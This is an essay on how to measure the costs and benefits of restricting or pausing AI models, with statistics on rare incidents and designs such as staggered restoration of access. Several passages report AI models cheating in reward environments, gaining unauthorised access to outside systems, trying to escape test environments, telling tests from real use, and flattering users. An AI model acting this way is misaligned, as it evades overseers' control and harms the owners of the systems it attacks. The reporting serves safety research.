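If the same is true of chatbots, a short outage will understate how much people substitute during a long restriction, because many people who would wait out an hour-long outage would open an account with a new provider if the restriction lasted a month. The rates for messaging services may not carry over to AI, because a messaging service is useful only if one's friends use it too, while people can switch chatbots on their own.

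Some of the switching lasted. Among the heaviest users of Meta's services, the share of time spent on those services fell further over the next four weeks. An outage can thus change the behaviour that researchers measure in later ones. If each ChatGPT outage leads a few more people to keep a second chatbot ready, the tenth will do less damage than the first, and the average effect across all outages won't accurately describe either.

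### An hour and a month

An hour-long outage can show how much of people's current activity stops immediately without a tool, but not how they would reorganise their work if the tool stayed unavailable. The 21 ChatGPT outages in He's data total about 35 trading hours over two years, and none lasted more than one trading day.

The effect could shrink over a longer period as people adapt, but it could also grow. In the first hour, an employee can turn to tasks that don't need AI, but after a few days those may run out.

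*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a diary study of ten frequent users in South Korea, most of them students, who agreed to work without AI chatbots for four days. Participants put tasks off, accepted lower quality in their writing, and asked other people for help. One private tutor changed her schedule or worked overtime because finding teaching materials took so much longer. A count of activity during a one-hour outage would miss most of these effects. Some participants also found that they understood their work better and felt more ownership of it.

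The study has no comparison group, and ten volunteers are too few to show how common these responses are. The volunteers may also have had less to lose than other users. One student said she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week.

The outcomes that respond within an hour may also be the wrong ones for measuring lost output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* follows more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopt successive generations of AI tools. Their commits rose by a cumulative 180%, but the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. An outage study of coding would have to rely on commits or something similar, because releases are too rare to measure by the hour. Its result could greatly overstate the loss of finished software.

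Outages also lack the effects that a restriction has because it is a policy. Users expect a broken service to return the same day, so they have little reason to cancel a contract, hire more staff or rebuild a product around another model. A government order can prompt them to do all of these, even if it lasts no longer than a bad outage, because it changes what they expect of future restrictions.

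## Whether a pause reduced harm or slowed progress

Output lost during a restriction shows up in daily records such as trades and pull requests. Hua, for example, could count the pull requests that developers opened on each of the 18 days without Fable 5. Prevented harm leaves no such record, so nobody can count the break-ins that criminals would have carried out on those days with the model's help. Serious misuse is also rare, and victims may discover it months later or never report it. Researchers who look equally hard for lost output and prevented harm are therefore more likely to find the lost output.

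### Counting rare events

If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none in a given period is e^(−λ), where λ is the number that would normally occur. This chance falls to 5% when λ is about 3. A pause without incidents is therefore evidence of a lower rate at the 5% level only if about three or more incidents would normally have happened in that time. The table applies the formula to an 18-day restriction that has no effect.

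| Usual rate | Incidents expected in 18 days | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | 0.05 | 95% |
| One a month | 0.6 | 55% |
| One a week | 2.6 | 8% |
| Two a week | 5.1 | 0.6% |

If incidents usually happen about once a month, 18 days without one are weak evidence that the restriction worked. The chance of seeing none in that time is 55% if the restriction had no effect and 74% if it halved the rate. If those two possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of a halving rises to only about 57%. Even a full month without incidents wouldn't rule out that the restriction made things worse, because the 95% upper limit on the rate would be three a month.

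A restriction is more likely to reduce misuse than to end it, and a reduction is harder to detect. Suppose a researcher compares the restricted period with an equally long period before it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halved rate, the researcher needs periods long enough that about 46 incidents would be expected in each at the usual rate. At one incident a month, the pause would have to last almost four years. If a long earlier record establishes the usual rate almost exactly, about 23 expected incidents are enough. The figure of 46 is calculated from the square root of each period's count, which has a standard deviation of about 0.5 unless the count is very small. The difference between two such square roots has a standard error of 0.71, so the smallest difference the study can detect with 80% probability is 2.8 × 0.71, or about 2. Halving the expected count, λ, lowers its square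 root by 0.29 × √λ, which reaches that size when λ is about 46.

Reports may not be independent, because one group of attackers may use the same flaw against many firms in a week. If every attack campaign produces five reports, a study needs about 230 reports per period, instead of the 46 it would need if reports were independent. Counts also don't reflect severity, so a restriction could prevent one disaster without noticeably changing the total.

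A few months without a catastrophe don't show that a model is safe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes how sceptics argued from such a period about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on a range of security tests and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. But if a model raised the rate of catastrophes from one in ten years to one a year, there would still be a 78% chance of none in the first three months.

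### When reporting changes

For more common incidents, the main difficulty is that the number of reports depends on how many incidents people notice and disclose. Suppose a restriction cuts the true number from 100 to 70, while better monitoring raises the share reported from 30% to 50%. Reports then rise from 30 to 35, so a real fall of 30% looks like an increase of 17%.

Before a training halt in summer 2026, OpenAI's monitoring focused on its internal use of frontier models and on its largest training runs. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that during the halt, OpenAI extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.) OpenAI should therefore detect a larger share of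 incidents than before, so a higher count after the halt would not show that its models had become more dangerous.

Anthropic made a similar change that summer. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the evaluations had finished. It then added a classifier that detects and blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier could raise the number of recorded attempts while lowering the number that succeed, so researchers have to decide in advance which of the two to count.

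Disclosure dates can also mislead. Anthropic searched for incidents in July because OpenAI had just disclosed one, so the two companies' reports appeared close together even if the incidents happened far apart. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. A chart by disclosure date would place these incidents after the summer halt and make the new safeguards look less effective. Anthropic announced the same month that it would regularly publish what it learns about its models' behaviour, which will increase the number of published problems even if the models behave no differently.

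Reporting delays make recent incident counts too low. If organisations report 60% of incidents within a month and the rest later, a researcher who counts incidents at the end of a month-long pause would see a 40% fall even if the pause had no effect. Researchers can correct for this by allowing the same time for reports to arrive for every period. Similarly, a company that improves its monitoring can run the new monitor on old logs to keep its counts comparable. Anthropic did part of this when it ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations.

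National cyberattack figures for autumn 2026 show how easily someone could misread a coincidence in timing. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, or fewer than 7 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

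The Japanese increase is far too large to be chance variation, though a few large campaigns could account for many of the reports. It came just after OpenAI halted training for a second time, on 25 September, but comparing the two is a poor way to judge whether the halt reduced attacks. A training halt leaves every released model available, and the British agency reported that attackers were using cheap open models or illicitly resold access. OpenAI's halt could hardly have changed the number of such attacks within three weeks.

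### Looking for AI in aggregate data

If the arrival of powerful models has not visibly changed a public data series, losing one of them for a few weeks probably won't either. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) can therefore help show which outcomes are worth studying. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used AI agents to collect and analyse public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms. It looked for changes in their rate of growth, with January 2026 as a possible turning point, and warns that some mistakes probably remain.

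The clearest acceleration was in reports of software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers can exploit.

| Software | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | Share marked as linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | at least 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
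| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

Counts of reported flaws don't measure harm, because a higher count can mean that defenders are finding and repairing more of them. A fall during a suspension might therefore mean that the suspension left software less safe. The number of flaws known to have been exploited is a closer measure of harm. METR quotes the security company VulnCheck, which found that this number rose by 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number of reported flaws rose by 45%. Exploitation can follow disclosure by months or years, so the gap may partly close later.

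Even the series that accelerated most would be of little use for studying a short restriction. At its 2026 pace, cURL would have about four reports in 18 days, and it would take more than seven months to collect the 46 needed to detect a halving. Microsoft has enough reports but releases most of its fixes on the second Tuesday of each month. In summer 2026, those days included 9 June and 14 July, and none fell within the 18 full days without Fable 5. The release schedule alone would therefore make a daily series fall steeply during the suspension.

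Epoch AI, a research group, looked for the effect of a single model, Mythos Preview. The number of high- or critical-severity flaws at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with the model's release to Project Glasswing's partners. But those partners also had usage credits from Anthropic, and OpenAI was funding a similar programme. More searching with older models might have found many of the same flaws. For example, if the organisations had tripled their searching and found flaws in proportion, the better model would account for only a factor of 1.2 of the 3.6-fold increase in May.

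Evidence from cURL supports this caution. After cURL's maintainers had checked its code with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that it is unclear how much better it was than earlier models given the same budget.

The model's advantage was much clearer in benchmarks, which mostly tested how well it could exploit known flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen of these benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. This lead makes it more plausible that withholding the model prevented harm, but it doesn't show how many attackers would have used the model or how many would have succeeded.

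### Mathematics and algorithms

METR considers an acceleration in mathematics likely but hard to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the preprint server arXiv rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but more papers don't necessarily contain more discoveries. Brand's *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) found no increase in the number of figures, tables or theorems per arXiv paper, and no reduction in errors in theorems since 2022.

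Solutions to listed open problems are closer to a measure of discovery, but there are few of them. Researchers solved 13 of the 100 problems on the mathematician Ben Green's list between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, they would solve about 1.2 between January and mid-August 2026. METR lists three solutions for that period, two of them found with AI. If the rate had not changed, there would still be about an 11% chance of three or more. The solutions may be important in themselves, but their number is not strong evidence that the rate has increased.

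METR found no clear acceleration in seven data series on the efficiency of algorithms. One series tracked the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the number of operations grows with the size of the matrices. Six improvements after 2010 had together lowered it by only 0.0024, to about 2.371. Two months after METR published its analysis, OpenAI released an AI-generated method that lowered it to 2.25, a drop 50 times as large, according to Maier (2026), *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. An analyst who had relied on the flat series in August would have badly underestimated how much AI would soon lower the exponent.

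Some advances may also be missing from public records, because AI companies have reasons to keep improvements to their algorithms secret. This is a serious problem for studying a training halt, which would affect work on those improvements first.

### The training halts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted parts of their model development in 2026, several times for safety reasons.

| Company and time | What stopped | For how long | What continued or resumed |
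|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Nothing, but the company discarded recent RL training of Mythos Preview | Three days of training lost | Training from an earlier version |
| Anthropic, April | Changes to the RL environments it used for its main models | About a month | Testing and repair of environments |
| OpenAI, July–August | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run | Smaller training runs, evaluations and product work |
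| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models, and some security evaluations | Several weeks | Most RL training by 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its latest models | From 25 September; OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed | Work on releases |
| Anthropic, November | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks | Existing models stayed available |

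An RL environment is a set of training tasks and the rules for scoring a model's attempts at them. The February rollback and the April freeze were responses to flawed environments that had rewarded models for cheating. Both companies' summer halts came after models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems.

None of these steps stopped a company's work altogether. During its summer halt, OpenAI continued other research and work on products for customers, according to Fortune (2026). On 18 August, its largest planned RL run was still on hold, as were many other jobs it had not yet moved to more secure systems. When Axios published *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, Anthropic had resumed most of its RL training but still had some high-risk environments paused. "Two weeks" and "several weeks" are therefore poor measures of how much training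 each company lost. The computing time that went unused or moved to other work would be a better measure, but neither company's statement gives it.

Even the dates of a pause can be uncertain, as with the September halt. It began on 25 September, and OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed, according to BNN Bloomberg. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI had resumed both RL training and internal use of its most advanced models. Training may have restarted before the announcement, so the halt lasted at most 28 days.

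Release dates don't reveal a halt either. Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026), an article on a small French news site, reports that OpenAI released a new model four days after announcing the September halt. Such a release depends on training the company had already finished. The halt would affect later models, whose original release dates OpenAI had not published.

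Anthropic's November delay is different because no particular incident prompted it. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company moved pretraining from November to January, mainly to improve its models' alignment and the security of their weights. If incidents later fell, the drop would therefore be less likely to reflect only a return to normal after an unusually bad month.

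### How far behind a halt leaves a model

A common measure of AI capability is the 50% time horizon, the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours, and time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026).

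If a halt of d days stops all progress and the company never catches up, the time horizon is lower by a factor of 2^(d/110), where 110 days is about 3.6 months.

| Length of halt | Time horizon of a model that would have reached 27 hours | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 25.2 hours | 7% |
| 14 days | 24.7 hours | 8% |
| 6 weeks | 20.7 hours | 23% |
| 60 days | 18.5 hours | 32% |
| 90 days | 15.3 hours | 43% |

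The last two rows correspond to a proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei suggested that the law should require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. If all progress stopped during the wait, the time horizon would be lower by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.8. In practice, some progress would continue because researchers could keep working with older models, as they could during the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself. A halt that stops only 40% of a company's progress for 11 days would lower the time horizon by less than 3%.

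These differences are small compared with the measurement uncertainty. METR's 2025 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 had a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper limit is 11 times the lower one, which is equivalent to about a year of progress at the current pace. Part of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all models, so METR can compare two models more precisely than the interval suggests. Even so, a 7% shortfall would be very hard to detect, while a factor of 1.8 might be visible over several models.

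A study also needs to forecast what the time horizon would have been without the halt, and small errors in the growth rate compound quickly. If the forecast assumes a doubling time of 3.6 months but the true figure is 4, it will be 12% too high after six months. An analyst could easily mistake that error for the effect of an 11-day halt.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows how hard it is to choose the right growth curve. The report fitted eight types of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted the capabilities of later models. Three of the measures had clearly accelerated, including METR's time horizon. The best overall fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and for other models. But several other curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine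 a precise growth rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, suggests that the recent pace may also be temporary, because the growing use of computing power while models answer questions may be speeding up growth.

### Catching up and slowing down

A company may recover the time it loses during a pause. While training is halted, its researchers can prepare experiments, repair faulty tasks and analyse earlier results, then train faster when the pause ends. If the company falls 14 days behind and afterwards progresses 10% faster than it would have without the pause, it catches up after 140 days. An evaluator who looks only at a model released six months later would find no delay, although the company was behind for most of that time.

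New safeguards can keep slowing training after a pause ends, because they continue to use computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If half of a training run's computing power goes to running the model under monitoring, the total rises by 10%, and a 100-day run takes 110 days on the same machines. Every such run would then lose almost as much time as it would in an 11-day halt. Researchers therefore have to specify whether they are estimating the effect of the halt alone or with the safeguards included.

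The repairs may also speed up later training. During its freeze in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards a model could get by cheating. A model trained less on such tasks may learn more useful skills.

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted RL training last summer, so comparing them doesn't show how either would have progressed without a halt. If one lost the equivalent of 14 days of progress and the other 10, difference-in-differences would give an effect of only 4 days.

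### Measuring the safety work

Companies usually halt training to gain time for safety work, so researchers can check whether they did that work. Safety work is easier to measure than incidents, because the company can observe it during the halt and doesn't have to wait for a rare event. Suitable measures include the share of training jobs that run in secure environments, the share that automated monitors cover, and the time between suspicious behaviour and an alert, for which OpenAI's target is 30 minutes.

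Anthropic's pause on feature work provides some evidence of this kind. Starting in April, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused development of most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Meeting the criteria can show that a team finished its tasks, but measuring the effect of the pause also requires an estimate of how much of the work Anthropic would have completed without the pause.

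Completed work may still fail to prevent harm. In July, after most of the teams had met their criteria, Anthropic disclosed three incidents. It acknowledged that the effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments. Counting reviewed environments would have treated these mistakes as finished work.

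An experiment can link safety work to harm more directly. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that models had cheated in or that reviewers had found vulnerable to cheating, then tested it in simulated versions of recent security incidents. The model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other simulated systems. It behaved worse than it had before this training and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. Researchers can repeat such simulations instead of waiting years for 46 real incidents.

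The result makes it more plausible that removing faulty environments prevents dangerous behaviour, but it doesn't show how much the April freeze achieved. Anthropic chose all 80 environments in the experiment for their faults, but it had flagged only a little over a tenth of the environments in its normal training. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates the harm that would have followed without the freeze.

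Simulations can also make a model look safer than it is, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, listed in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor found that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests from capability tests, often because an environment looks fake.

### Two readings of "no effect"

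When a study finds no change in harm or progress, the pause may have had no effect, or it may have had one that the study couldn't detect. Suppose researchers count 40 attacks before a pause and 38 in an equally long period during it. The estimated fall is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 39% to a rise of 48%. Now suppose a second study finds 4,000 attacks before and 3,980 during. If the attacks are independent and the share that victims report has not changed, this result excludes any fall of more than about 5%. Only the second study is good evidence that the pause had little effect on the number of attacks.

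The effect of OpenAI's halts on progress is ambiguous in the same way. METR still found rapid growth in November, after both halts, but this doesn't show that they made no difference. METR would probably have reported much the same growth if OpenAI had permanently lost two weeks, because the resulting shortfall of 8% is too small to stand out.

OpenAI reported that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". This is evidence that some work slowed down, although the company has an interest in showing that it made sacrifices for safety. Its statement is compatible with METR's finding, since individual projects can fall weeks behind without visibly changing the industry-wide trend.

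## Designing restrictions so that their effects can be measured

Most of the studies described so far had to find a comparison group after the restriction was over. A developer or regulator can create one in advance by planning who loses or regains access on which day. Emergencies often leave no time to plan the shutdown this way. Anthropic had only hours to act in June 2026, and leaving Fable 5 on for a random half of its customers would have defied the government's order. But the model then stayed off for 18 days, which was long enough to plan its return.

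### Restoring access in random order

*The stepped wedge trial design* (Brown and Lilford, 2006) describes trials that introduce an intervention to one group after another, in random order, until every group has it. A developer can restore access to an AI model in the same way. The groups still waiting then show what would have happened without the model. Fable 5 returned to most customers on a single day, so there was no such group.

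Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues (2015) argue in *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* that delaying people's access solely for research is ethical only when there is real doubt about whether the intervention works. The case for delay is much stronger when a gradual rollout is unavoidable, for instance because the developer lacks the computing capacity to serve everyone at once. Some people would then have to wait anyway, and a lottery is a fair way to choose them.

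Some customers should get access first instead of entering the lottery, such as a hospital that relies on the model or a security team repairing a flaw that attackers are exploiting. The estimate then doesn't cover these customers, who may benefit most. If the original danger remains, nobody should get the model back for the sake of a study.

The developer can randomize when individual customers or whole regions regain access. Randomizing by region is better when customers affect one another, but there are fewer regions than customers. If four regions regain access one at a time, there are only 24 possible orders, so a randomization test cannot give a p-value below 1/24.

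### An example with 200 organisations

Suppose 200 customer organisations have lost access to a model, and the developer restores it to another 50 of them, chosen at random, at the start of each of four weeks. The outcome is the number of bug fixes an organisation ships in a week. The estimand is the average effect over weeks 1 to 3, across all 200 organisations, of having the model back instead of still waiting for it. The figures below are invented.

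| Week | Organisations with access | Their average fixes | Organisations waiting | Their average fixes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 84 | 150 | 80 | +4 |
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 100 | 82 | +5 |
| 3 | 150 | 84 | 50 | 78 | +6 |
| 4 | 200 | 87 | 0 | – | – |

Each comparison is between organisations in the same week. In this example, an organisation gains 4 fixes in its first week back, 6 in its second and 8 in its third. The difference grows because of this rise and because more organisations have had time to benefit by week 3. The average difference over the three weeks is 5 fixes.

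Comparing each organisation with its own past would be less reliable. Week 3 was slow, perhaps because of a holiday, and the average for organisations still waiting fell to 78 fixes. The third group averaged 82 both in week 2, while waiting, and in week 3, with the model, so a before-and-after comparison would miss the model's true effect of +4 fixes. In week 4, no group was still waiting, so separating the model's effect from other changes would require an assumption about the underlying trend. Hargreaves and colleagues therefore recommend relying mainly on the period when some groups have the intervention and others don't.

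The organisations' earlier output makes the estimate more precise. If weekly output varies between organisations with a standard deviation of 20 fixes, the standard error in week 2 is 20 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or 2.8, and the study would miss an effect of 5 fixes more than half the time. Roth and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, correct for differences that existed before anyone regained access:

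estimate = difference now − β × difference before

Difference-in-differences always sets β to 1. With a lottery, any fixed value of β gives the right answer on average, so the researcher can choose the one with the smallest standard error. If an organisation's output before and after has a correlation of 0.9, the best β is about 0.9, and the standard error falls to 1.2, from 2.8 when the earlier data are ignored. If the correlation is only 0.5, the best β is about 0.5, and setting it to 1 is no better than ignoring the earlier data. Roth and Sant'Anna applied their method to a training programme that Chicago police officers took at randomly chosen times. Their analysis could rule out a fall in complaints of more than 13%, whereas an earlier analysis of the same programme could rule out only falls of more than 33%.

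The lottery also justifies a permutation test, which does not assume that outcomes fluctuate similarly across organisations. A computer repeats the draw thousands of times and counts how often a redrawn order of return gives an estimate at least as large as the one from the actual order.

### Substitutes, queues and the original loss

Organisations waiting for access will use other models, so the +5 is the benefit of the restored model over the best available substitutes. Some organisations will keep their substitute after they regain access. If only 40% return to the restored model, and access makes no difference to the rest, the average benefit to those that return is 5/0.4, or 12.5 fixes.

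*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case of this kind. When Microsoft had few licences for its office assistant, 56 firms distributed some of them by lottery among more than 6,000 workers. Workers with a licence spent 12 minutes less a week reading email, but only 38% of them used the assistant in an average week. Regular users saved an estimated 31 minutes. Most workers could also use other AI tools such as ChatGPT, so neither figure measures the benefit of AI compared with no AI. Most firms kept their highest-priority staff out of the lottery because participants had only a 50% chance of a licence.

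Organisations that know when they will regain access may postpone work until then. That lowers output in the waiting group and raises it in the restored group, so the model seems more valuable than it is. Telling each organisation its date only shortly beforehand reduces this error but makes planning harder for customers. If the substitutes become less crowded and faster as other customers leave them, the waiting organisations get more done, which shrinks the difference between the groups and makes the model seem less valuable.

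This design measures only the effect of restoring the model. All 200 organisations lost access on the same day, so the lottery provides no comparison group for the initial loss. They may since have adapted to a substitute, so the gain from restoring the model is a poor measure of the loss in the first week. The returning product may also differ from the old one, as Fable 5 did when it returned with a new safety classifier. To estimate the original loss, researchers still have to use a forecast or compare customers with different levels of exposure.

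The lottery causes no extra loss of access only if the developer had to restore access gradually anyway. If it could have served everyone in week 1, the 150 organisations that had to wait would lose a total of 300 weeks of access, or 1,200 to 2,400 fixes at 4 to 8 per organisation per week. That developer could instead restore access to two groups a few days apart, which would still allow a comparison for outcomes that respond quickly.

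### Lowering limits in stages

A developer can also leave a model on and lower the usage limit for different customers at different times. The closest evidence comes from a company that lowered a minimum usage requirement rather than a maximum. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a medical-device firm in China that required about 5,000 employees to send its internal AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. In July 2025, headquarters lowered the target to 100 in a memo that some branches took as an order and others as a guideline. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 adopted the lower target that month, eight adopted it later in the year and 15 never did.

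Gong and colleagues compared employees in branches that had switched to the lower target with employees in branches that had not yet switched or never did. The lower target reduced use by 29 queries per employee a month, or 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the fall. Sales per salesperson rose by 7%. The researchers shuffled the switching dates among the branches 1,000 times, and few of the placebo estimates were as extreme as the real ones. Employees in branches that had not switched continued to cluster near 200 queries, so news of the lower target had probably not changed their behaviour.

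These results are more convincing than a before-and-after comparison, but nobody assigned the dates at random. A branch that acts quickly on an ambiguous memo may be better managed in other ways. Before the change, the branches that later switched averaged 88 queries per employee a month and the others 67, a gap that is not statistically significant but not small. The sales figures come from only eight branches. The estimated change in useful queries, −2.7, has a confidence interval from about −12 to +6, so the lower target may also have removed a fair amount of useful work. Headquarters could have settled the doubt about management by drawing lots for the dates.

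The effect of the original 200-query target is unknown because it began in every branch at once. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief asked engineers to double their merged pull requests with AI. Everyone there also received the request in the same month, so the study could not separate its effect from those of other company-wide changes. It instead compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, and found an immediate rise of about 12% in pull requests. But developers chose when to start, so this is weaker evidence than a staggered request would have given.

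A reduced usage limit is uninformative if few customers reach it, because the average effect across all customers is then heavily diluted. It is also the wrong safeguard when a single answer could enable serious harm, since a cap of 100 answers does not hinder an attacker who needs only one.

### Holdout groups during a rollback

When a developer replaces one version of a model with another, it can keep a small random group of users on the old version. Companies already have the software for this. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes experiments that assigned a small random share of eligible users to different versions for 5 to 14 days. The researchers also checked that each version received its intended share of users. If 10,000 users should split evenly but the groups come out at 5,200 and 4,800, the difference is very unlikely to be due to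 chance, and the assignment or the record of it is probably faulty.

The improvements from successive experiments were not summed, because the experiments had different users, dates and comparison versions. Keeping one group of users on the original version throughout would show the cumulative effect directly.

Whether a holdout group is ethical depends on which version it keeps. Once OpenAI knew that a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users, it could not reasonably have left a random group on that update. But a group that stays on the old version when an update is released faces no new risk. If the update proves harmful, the developer can withdraw it from everyone at once and still compare the two groups over the days when both versions were in use.

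Leaving even a small group with access can defeat the purpose of a security restriction. If one user in 100,000 would use a model for an attack, a random group of 10,000 users has about a 10% chance of including at least one attacker, and a group of 100,000 has a 63% chance. When one remaining user could cause the harm, the developer should remove access for everyone and make its comparison when access returns instead.

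### Alternating periods with and without a feature

In a switchback experiment, everyone in a company or city has a feature during some randomly chosen periods and not during others. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that wants to test new prices. Giving the new prices to only some drivers would affect the other drivers' business, so the company switches prices for the whole city. Engineers who share code affect one another's work in a similar way.

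The main difficulty is carryover, when one period's setting still affects the next. For a 12-day experiment in which a setting's effects last two more days, Bojinov and colleagues recommend tossing a coin to choose the setting on days 1, 5, 7 and 9 and keeping it unchanged between tosses. The analysis uses a day only if the setting was the same on that day and the two days before. On average, 7 of the last 10 days qualify under this plan, compared with 2.5 if the company tosses a coin every day.

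Such experiments are often imprecise, because the number of tosses matters more than the number of users. Four tosses allow only 16 schedules, so the p-value from a randomisation test can't fall below 1/16. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) extends the design to several units, each with its own tosses. Five regions with four tosses each have more than a million possible schedules, but this helps only if the regions don't affect one another.

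Turning a feature on for some days and off for others suits features whose effects fade quickly, such as web search inside a chatbot or a stricter safety classifier. This design is of little use for measuring the effects of losing a whole model for months. People would save their difficult work for the days with access, which would exaggerate the model's value, and they would have no reason to reorganise their work around a substitute. The design is also unsafe against deliberate misuse, because an attacker can wait for a day when the feature is on.

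### Eligibility cut-offs

A regulator may want to restore access by merit instead of by lottery. If it admits every organisation that scores at least 70 in a security review, researchers can use regression discontinuity to compare those at or just above 70 with those just below.

Comparing organisations just above and just below the line gives a less precise estimate than a lottery. Of the 200 organisations in the earlier example, perhaps 10 would fall in each group. The standard error without adjustment for earlier output would then be 20 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or 8.9 fixes, compared with 2.8 for the lottery in week 2. The estimate would also apply only to organisations near the line. A lottery among those scoring between 65 and 75 would allow a wider comparison, if the regulator considers all of them safe enough.

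A cut-off is useless for measuring effects if organisations can adjust their scores to pass it. In Gong and colleagues' study, 12% of the employees who used the assistant under the higher target sent exactly 200 queries, which shows how closely people can aim at a known threshold. The comparison is also invalid if the same score brings other benefits, such as a government contract. A regulator should set the cut-off according to risk and never lower it to give researchers a larger sample.

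Companies often introduce products by region, change prices or limit discounts to certain customers, and these decisions could provide evidence at little extra cost. Without such evidence, it can be hard to tell whether an AI tool caused a change in how people work. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) reports that, among 5,346 GitHub developers, the number of programming languages a developer worked in rose by 2.5 in the month of first using Claude Code, from an average of 0.9. But someone who has just started a project in an unfamiliar language has a good reason to install Claude Code that month, so the project could explain both the installation and the increase in languages.

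Quispe and Xu ran a placebo test with adoption dates set a year too early and found no effect. This makes a pre-existing trend unlikely, but it can't rule out new projects as the explanation, since those would begin around the real adoption date. They suggest that the question could be settled using regional rollouts of free access, price changes or eligibility cut-offs for institutional subscriptions. None of these is guaranteed to work. A price change that applies to everyone on the same day leaves no comparison group, and a rollout in three or four regions has the same weakness as a study of three or four countries.

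### When people won't go without AI

Random assignment also fails if people refuse to accept it. METR (2026) reported this problem in a February update on its experiments with experienced open-source developers. In the first experiment, run in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. A second experiment began that August and collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, who described each task before a random draw decided whether they could use AI for it.

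| Developers in the second experiment | Change in time per task with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 who had also taken part in the first | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

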